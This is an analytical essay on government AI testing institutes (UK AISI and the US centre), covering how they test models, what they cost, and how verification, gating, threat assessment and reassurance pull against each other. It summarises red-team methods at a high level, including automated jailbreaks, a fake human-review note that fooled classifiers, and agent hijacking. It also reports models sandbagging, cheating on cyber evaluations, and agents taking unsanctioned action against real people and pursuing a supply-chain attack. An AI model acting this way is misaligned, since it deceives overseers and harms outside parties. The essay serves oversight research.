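# Conflicts between the roles of a government AI testing institute

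## What government AI testing institutes are and how they work

A government AI testing institute is a public body that measures the capabilities, safeguards and risks of advanced AI models. Its staff test models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude to try to find out what harm they could do, either through misuse or by themselves, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They report their findings to the company that built the model (the developer) and to their government. Developers also test their models, but they profit from releasing them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created the UK's institute, in a New York Times report that The Star also published, as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

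The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart both date from 2023. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It has had three names, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

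### A pre-deployment test, step by step

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its public release. Outsiders can do this only if the company gives them access to the model, so the process starts with an access agreement. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

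This access is voluntary, and a developer that has worked with an institute for years can still withhold a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. Five months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts how the report came up in the House of Commons.

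Developers also differ in how much access they give testers. Some testers get roughly what a customer gets, which is the ability to send prompts and read the replies, while others can inspect the model's internal workings and read the company's documents about it. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches on its website, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. These statements are hard to reconcile, though access probably differs between companies.

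The second step is to get the right version of the model. A released model refuses many dangerous requests. Testers learn something about the safeguards from a refusal, but very little about the model's underlying knowledge, which users can reach when safeguards fail. For tests of raw capability, developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST reported.

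Testing the safeguards themselves requires a model with its protections in place and a team of testers who play the attacker (a red team). In 2026, The New York Times watched four members of AISI's red team ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a materials list and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

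The third step, elicitation, tries to draw out a model's full ability, because removing refusals does not make a model do its best work. Testers rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a code interpreter, let it work through a task in many stages and allow it more attempts. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that the purpose is to avoid underestimating what models can do. A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much computing time. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of full ability, and a determined criminal with more patience than the testers might get further.

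Standard evaluations cap how much computing time an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) may use. In a mid-2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described experiments in which it raised those caps and found that the measured capability changed, as did the apparent speed of progress from model to model. An institute with little money for computing will therefore tend to underestimate what models can do. Models may also sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and it also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

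The next step is scoring, which is almost automatic for some tasks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model either recovers a piece of hidden data from a computer system or it doesn't. AISI also runs longer simulations, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster. A human expert or a second language model has to judge free-form answers, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure. If a language model is the judge, somebody has to check its judgments, and AISI has published a statistical method for doing this.

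Testers also read the logs of what the model did, because a good score can mislead too. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut has not shown the skill being tested. The floor described above therefore holds only if someone has checked how the model reached its answer. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Even a sound score means little to a minister without a comparison. Testers can compare a model with earlier models, or measure its "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift is closer to what governments care about, but it is harder to measure because it requires human participants. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027.

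This testing is itself risky. Testers run agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment that they try to seal off from the outside world. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

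The testers then report to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his team shares the weaknesses it finds, and that the company tries to fix them and reports back. A UK government factsheet on AISI's work credits it with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The company makes those decisions, and may delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead as planned.

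The last step is the report to government, which can use the findings in public warnings, as ministers did after AISI tested Mythos. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April 2026, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. They relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Many other findings are shared only with certain agencies and companies. In the United States, evaluators from across government may join a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified facilities.

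### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. DSIT (2025), the technology department at the time, called the change a "reset" and tied it to national security. According to the copy of the announcement in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute also gained a new team on criminal misuse and a closer partnership with the national security community. Its mission statement changed less than its name. In October 2024 the institute aimed to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". According to its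 AI Security Institute page on the government website, it now aims to give governments a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and its staff also develop and test mitigations.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved there too (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), so AISI's testers now work in the same department as the officials whose job is to spread the use of AI. AISI can also write directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and on 30 November 2026 Downing Street published a letter it had sent him (AI Security Institute, 2026).

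The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts. They come from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many recruits gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages in industry. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the spring of 2026. Henry de Zoete was director by September, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to ask for a meeting.

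DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it. If ministers spread the extra money evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, AISI would have about £100 million a year.

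### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST in 2023, under President Biden, and became CAISI in June 2025 (both dates are from the wiki EA Crux Project). In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, a usage that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

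CAISI's remit is wider and more commercial than AISI's. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* first lists the centre's role as industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its other tasks include work on voluntary standards, unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of adversaries' systems. The centre is also meant to represent US interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. In March 2026, slides presented by CAISI's chief of staff put the spread of AI through the US economy at the top of the centre's focus areas (NIST, 2026).

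The centre has no permanent director. One director served for only days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The head of NIST is filling in.

The same story gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, supports the $10 million figure, but as a ceiling. It sets aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Members of Congress used the same number in an April 2026 letter on the next year's budget, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used that spring, or eight times CAISI's budget. The extra £120 million would widen the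 gap.

### Legal footing

AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model or stop a release. The US centre's published task list contains no such power either, only voluntary agreements. Much of the centre's mission rests on directives from the secretary of commerce, which a later secretary could rewrite. A US Senate bill has a section on the centre, but under a title about "voluntary" standards and evaluation tools. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs because it enforces the EU's AI Act. Government institutes also compare methods through an international network launched in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

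Several plans for managing advanced AI rely on a testing institute, but they give it different roles. In some, it checks whether a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit, and in some, its findings determine whether a model may be released. In others, it advises confidentially on what a rival's models could do to the nation, or gives the public assurances they can trust that the risks are under control. Can one institute, working with models that developers lend it, do all of these jobs, or does doing one well make it unfit for another?

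## What each of the four roles requires

### Verification

Verification means checking whether a developer or a state has kept to an agreed limit, or has told the truth about a model. It matters most to people who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and monitors any run above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.

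Before a monitored run starts, the government responsible must give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause. Inspectors can also visit sites where a member suspects a hidden project, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the host must let them in within 24 hours. Under the draft, however, such a visit needs a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either power could veto an inspection of its own territory.

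Much of this work consists of tracking chips and reading code, which is quite different from what testing institutes do now. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because inspectors can count it in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Model testing is secondary in the draft. The technical body would test permitted models to learn whether the limits are still low enough. They may not stay low enough for long, because on past trends the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

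A newer proposal, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, would also need verification because it depends on a joint regulatory regime with China.

### Gating

Gating means deciding whether a developer may release a model or customers may use it, or supplying the finding that determines that decision. Licensing is the clearest case. Scher and colleagues cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and other researchers, as a proposal for governments to regulate and license AI development. A licence for an AI model would work like one for a nuclear plant, whose operator needs government approval before starting.

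An institute that supplies the deciding finding needs good tests, access that the developer cannot refuse, and a pass mark that it sets before seeing the results. It also has to be able to defend a failing grade against a company with a lot of money at stake.

A gate makes a model's release depend on the government's approval. Testing alone does not do this, even if it is compulsory or takes place before release. The US centre already tests unreleased models. When it announced its newest testing agreements in May 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering "pre-clearance" of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Pre-clearance would have required the government's approval for release, which the agreements did not.

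In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend compulsory testing without licensing. They would require government tests of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping people make weapons, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But they doubt that licensing would work, since the best safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers partly liable when someone uses a model to cause great harm.

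### Threat assessment

Threat assessment means telling one's own government how a model, including a foreign one, could help or harm the nation. Hendrycks and colleagues need it for deterrence, the central part of their strategy. They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

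Deterrence of this kind requires a government to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is running a consumer chatbot. If it gets this wrong, it may attack the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose gathering the information through espionage and, where rivals agree, inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could one day carry out the inspections and report only a verdict, so that no human inspector learns the other side's secrets.

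The US government has given part of this role to its testing centre, CAISI. The White House presents its 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, as part of a race for "global dominance" in AI. Under the plan, CAISI leads tests of American models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also leads assessments of adversaries' systems, which may contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control) or spread foreign influence. These assessments should cover how widely Americans use foreign AI and who is ahead in the international competition.

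A further reason the plan gives for testing American models is that the United States leads in AI, so the risks of its models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. An American developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model therefore also helps it forecast Chinese capabilities.

AGORA's plain-text copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes two more tasks for CAISI. It is to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects, and to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The plan does not require models to be approved before release, and developers decide whether and how to release them.

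### Reassurance

Reassurance means giving the public grounds to trust that risks are known and managed. An institute can do this only if it would also publish bad news, because the public has no reason to believe an institute that releases only comforting results.

The plan that comes closest to needing this role is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research, requiring transparency and monitoring failures. They oppose licences, partly because they think a state should not restrict freedom based on contested beliefs about AI. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, they add that attempts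 to keep powerful AI in few hands are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor want public evidence that people with very different views of AI could accept. They do not use the word "reassurance", but a public body would need the same evidence to reassure anyone honestly.

Laboratory tests would supply only some of the evidence an institute needs. One example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation its predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. To catch errors like this, an institute would have to monitor AI systems where people use them after release.

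### The roles compared

| Role | Who is the client? | What is the question? | Must the tested party consent? | Who may see the result? | Which error costs most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parties to an agreement | Has this developer or state kept to the limit and told the truth? | Yes, on joining; after that it must accept checks under the agreed rules | The parties | Accusing a party that has complied, unless the violation could itself be catastrophic |
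| Gating | The authority that controls release | May this model go out, and with what safeguards? | No; the law must compel access | The authority and the developer; the public learns the decision | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Threat assessment | The institute's own government | What could this model do to the nation or for it? | For unreleased domestic models, unless the law compels access; not for foreign ones | Officials with clearance | Missing a threat |
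| Reassurance | The public | Do the responsible people know the risks, and are they managing them? | For access to unreleased models, unless the law compels it; not for publication | Everyone | Calling a dangerous model safe |

CAISI's remit, as described in the charter for a January hearing (House Science Committee, 2026), already combines several of these roles. In May 2026 NIST reported that the centre's earlier partnerships with developers had new terms to reflect the Action Plan. Developers therefore lend their models under agreements that the government has adapted to a national security strategy.

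### How certain a finding has to be

Tests rarely prove that a model is dangerous or harmless. They change the odds, and somebody then has to decide whether the odds justify doing something. Call the probability that the model is dangerous p. Acting against a harmless model has a cost F, the cost of a false alarm. Leaving a dangerous model alone has a cost M, the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is justified when doing nothing would cost at least as much, that is, when p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, the rule is:

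p ≥ F / (F + M)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of danger reaches 10%.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 models (1%) are dangerous. The institute's test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 90 dangerous models and 495 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of being dangerous, or about 15%, even though the test seems fairly good. What may the institute's clients do on the basis of a 15% chance?

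| Action | F : M | Probability of danger at which it is justified | Justified at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn ministers | 1 : 49 | 2% or more | Yes |
| Hold a release | 1 : 9 | 10% or more | Yes |
| Accuse a treaty partner | 9 : 1 | 90% or more | No |
| Tell the public the model is safe | 1 : 99 | 1% or less | No |

In the treaty case, a model is "dangerous" if it breaks the agreed limit. The rule works in reverse in the last row. There, F is the harm from withholding an all-clear from a harmless model, M is the harm from giving one to a dangerous model, and the all-clear is justified only at or below the threshold.

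So the same test result is strong enough to justify delaying a product launch but far too weak to justify accusing China of cheating. To raise the probability from 15% to 90%, the institute could run further, different tests. If the tests' errors were independent, a second positive result would raise the probability to about 77% and a third to about 98%. Alternatively, the institute could use a single test with a false alarm rate of about one in a thousand instead of one in twenty. An institute can often lower its false alarm rate by raising the score at which it flags a model, but it will then miss more dangerous models, which is the error a minister waiting for a warning most needs it to avoid.

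A clean result looks much better, but whether it justifies an all-clear depends heavily on how many models are dangerous to begin with. The test passes 10 dangerous models and 9,405 harmless ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, well under the 1% limit for an all-clear. If 10% of models were dangerous, that chance would rise to 1.2%, and the all-clear would no longer be justified. As models become more capable, the dangerous share could grow, and the same clean result would then give an institute less reason to reassure anyone.

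The ratios are also open to dispute, and I think the 9:1 for an accusation is the most debatable. Scher and colleagues would have good reason to reject it if the suspected violation were a secret superintelligence project, since they think a miss could end in human extinction. Their draft partly avoids the problem by starting with mild steps. A government with a concern first asks the other side for an explanation, and the other side must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. Inspections and sanctions can follow, with military action as a last resort. A mistaken question does little damage, so a 15% suspicion easily justifies asking one.

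Some people want far lower thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues would like the tolerated risk of losing control of AI to stay near three in a million, which they say was the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. Under the rule above, this means treating a miss as roughly 330,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The clean result in the example leaves a risk of about 1,060 in a million, about 350 times that limit.

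Putting numbers on any of this is also open to objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI risk has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection counts heavily against the 1% in the example, but less against the detection and false alarm rates, which an institute can estimate by testing models whose abilities it already knows. The order of the thresholds doesn't depend on p. Whatever the true probability, an accusation needs stronger evidence than a warning if a false accusation does more harm, relative to a miss, than a needless warning does.

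The ratios are value judgments, and testers have no special expertise in how bad a delayed product or a broken treaty would be.

### The argument from shared measurements

There is a simple argument for giving all four roles to one institute. Every plan needs a government that can measure what advanced models can do, and the plans all need the same measurements. Few people can make them, so a country should gather those people in one place. A result is the same whoever asked for it, so one institute can serve every plan.

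All the plans need measurement. Scher and colleagues want the US government to set up a team to assess models now, long before any treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues want compulsory tests, the Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of several kinds of evaluation, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise in government. Support also comes from outside these camps. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) called the section on government evaluations one of the plan's most promising. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, and its writers have joined Narayanan and Kapoor to look for shared ground in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

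The plans need only some of the same measurements. Tests of whether a model can hack a network or help to make a pathogen would be useful to all of them. But the MIRI treaty mainly limits the amount of computation, which inspectors check by examining chips and code, without testing the model. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese propaganda would be of little use to a licensing authority concerned about biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how people use AI at work, which a hacking test can't measure. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

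The best practical reason to keep the testers together is that expertise is scarce, at least for now. Many testers would also need security clearances and specialised facilities, which are expensive to duplicate. But if they all work together, every client inherits the same blind spots. The three positive tests that would justify an accusation in the example count as three separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent, and the errors of one team using the same methods probably aren't. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators, ideally competing with each other, over one in charge of everything.

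A finished measurement is the same whoever asked for it. If a model completed 7 out of 10 simulated attacks, that is true for both the defence ministry and the newspapers. But before the test, somebody chose the attacks, the computing budget and the score that counts as alarming, and the right choices depend on which error the client most wants to avoid. The client may also affect which models are available to test, since a developer has less reason to voluntarily lend a model to an institute that can block its release.

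The argument fails at its last step, because an institute that can make a measurement can't necessarily serve everyone who needs it. Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased American model can break into power grids. Under a moratorium that takes effect when a model crosses a danger threshold, this finding is a reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such a moratorium because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", so a defence ministry may see the same finding as a reason to buy the model.

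The rules on disclosure are even harder to reconcile, because no single institute could follow all three for the same finding. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. An institute assessing threats for the United States would have to keep the finding from Beijing, at least until the grid operators had repaired their systems. To reassure the public, the institute would have to publish enough for outsiders to judge whether the danger was under control.

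## Voluntary access and independence from developers

Neither AISI nor the US centre can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both rely on the companies they assess for access. Whether this reliance could affect what they find and report depends on the kind of independence in question, because an institute can have one kind and lack another.

### Kinds of independence

Neither institute has legal independence, which would let it obtain a model and report on it without the developer's agreement. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, but it is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

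Both institutes depend on developers less for money than for access to models. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't cut their budgets if their findings embarrass it. However, OpenAI and Microsoft back AISI's Alignment Project, which works on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI could look for other supporters if these two left, but only OpenAI can give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

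Staff independence means the testers have nothing to gain from the companies they test. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by the spring of 2026. In a New York Times report carried by The Star, Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice, but the right one.

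Selling shares removes a financial interest, but not ties to former colleagues or possible future employers. Some of AISI's recruits from AI companies call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and the labs are an obvious place for them to go. The US centre has similar ties. Collin Burns, who was its director for four days in April 2026 before officials reportedly pushed him out, had worked at Anthropic, according to Axios. A ban on hiring from the labs would remove this conflict, but it would also deprive the institutes of much of the expertise that makes them useful.

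Independence of information means that an institute can learn what it needs without taking the developer's word for it. Independence of publication means that it can release a damaging finding without the developer's consent. Both depend largely on the access agreements. (Independence from ministers is a separate problem, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how the US centre's staff came to report informally to a White House office.)

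### What the agreements give and withhold

The US centre's access began in 2024, when it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the framework for giving the institute access to major new models, and says the institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda. The agreements it announced in May 2026 brought the number of developers that let it test models before release to five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

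NIST described the product improvements that should follow from testing as "voluntary", so a developer is apparently free to leave a reported weakness unfixed. The announcement mentions no duty to hand over every new model, no minimum time for testing, no penalty for refusing and no right for CAISI to publish its results, though the agreements may contain such terms. Six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's version had disappeared from its website. The link led to an error page and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

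Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, praised CAISI as the right body to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

The British government has published some of its memoranda, so outsiders can check their terms. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind promises to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange more information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is also not binding, and its terms are looser. It says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.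 Neither text has a clause on who may publish test results or on what happens if the company withholds a model.

Both memoranda also cover work that has little to do with testing. Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI will help find uses for its models across government and may take part in plans for AI infrastructure. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that the government signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic, on using Claude in public services, when it renamed AISI.

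DSIT evidently saw a risk in this mixture. The Google DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in procurement. These terms protect rival bidders but give little protection to a tester whose findings would embarrass a company that ministers want as a partner.

The largest known gap in AISI's access is the lack of information on training that the New York Times reported. A tester who has not seen the training data can't rule out that the model was trained on tasks very similar to those in the test. The tester also can't check how much computation the developer used, which is the main thing an inspector would need to know under a treaty like MIRI's. AISI's access is good enough to find weaknesses in safeguards but poorly suited to verifying what a developer says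 about its training.

### When a developer stops cooperating

A simple model shows when voluntary access is likely to end. Let b be the developer's benefit from testing, such as free expert security work and a better reputation with customers. Let q be the chance, as the developer sees it, that the test produces a damaging finding, and c the cost of that finding. Let s be the penalty for refusing access, whether a fine or bad publicity. Granting access is worth b − qc to the developer on average, and refusing is worth −s. The developer therefore keeps granting access while

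b − qc ≥ −s

or, rearranged, while q ≤ (b + s) / c.

The numbers are illustrative. If b = 10 and c = 50, a developer that faces no penalty grants access as long as the chance of a damaging finding is at most 10/50, or 0.2. A penalty of 10 raises this limit to 20/50, or 0.4. A penalty of 40 raises it to 1, so the developer would grant access even if a damaging finding were certain.

Voluntary access fails first for the models that most need testing. Suppose that half of a company's models each have a 10% chance of producing a damaging finding and the other half a 30% chance. If the company can withhold models without penalty, the institute sees only the safer half. It then records damaging findings for 10% of the models it tests, although the rate across all the company's models is 20%. Even if the institute did every test perfectly, its results would give ministers too optimistic a view of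 the company's models.

An institute that fears losing access has little influence over s, which depends on legislators and the press, but it can change the other three quantities. It can raise b by offering the developer more help. In the example, doubling b to 20 raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.4, as much as the penalty of 10 did. Halving c to 25 has the same effect, and the institute can reduce c by making its reports vaguer or keeping them private. It can also lower q by allowing the model fewer attempts, spending less on computing or leaving out the test most likely to find a problem. None of this requires bad faith. A manager can lower q without writing anything false by deciding, a few days before a launch, that the team has tried hard enough.

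Some concessions are reasonable. If an institute gives a developer time to repair a flaw before describing it in public, the finding harms the developer less and is also less useful to criminals. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell when an institute has softened its findings, because it may have good security reasons for delaying or shortening a report.

The accounts from the institutes, the developers and the New York Times describe no case in which either institute softened a test or a report, and some evidence suggests that neither has. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, and it published its findings on Mythos within a week.

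This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If every leading model has major gaps, reporting them does little to put any one company at a disadvantage. AISI's main finding about Mythos, that it was unusually good at hacking, matched the reason Anthropic had already given for withholding it. AISI also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders might never learn that it had softened a report. A published finding that delayed a profitable launch against the developer's wishes would be much better evidence.

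The model leaves out other governments, which can discourage developers from granting access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed this in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on the Telegraph. In the model, the request lowered b. It might help explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September. If so, nothing AISI had done to earn the company's trust would have made a difference.

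### Repairing safeguards and then assessing them

An institute can also lose some independence by helping developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for working with developers: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. NIST likewise reported in 2025 that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers". Auditors call the resulting problem self-review. People who judge work they helped produce have a reason to think well of it, and may overlook the same faults twice.

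On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

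AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and closer. From May 2025 it looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, especially universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

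Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers. Testers could get past early versions by adding a note falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards against that whole class of attack. The testers built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

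These are real flaws, and finding them took skill. Self-review becomes a problem when the institute judges the result. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the collaboration had substantially strengthened the safeguards, but AISI was judging a system that OpenAI had improved on its advice. AISI's short post gave no details of the flaws and referred readers to the companies' websites, so the public learned about the findings mainly from the companies being tested.

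The improvement may also be narrower than it seemed. OpenAI tuned its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had discovered. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a new one and set off many warnings while doing so. This is good evidence that the safeguards had become harder for AISI to defeat, but attackers who use other methods might do better. A fairer final test would use people who hadn't helped fix the safeguards and didn't know which attacks the developer had prepared for.

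Retesting a repair is normal in computer security, and self-review is a fairly minor problem while AISI only gives advice. The problem would be worse if AISI's verdict decided whether a model could go on sale. To stop a release, AISI would then have to admit that it had missed a flaw or that months of its own advice had not been enough.

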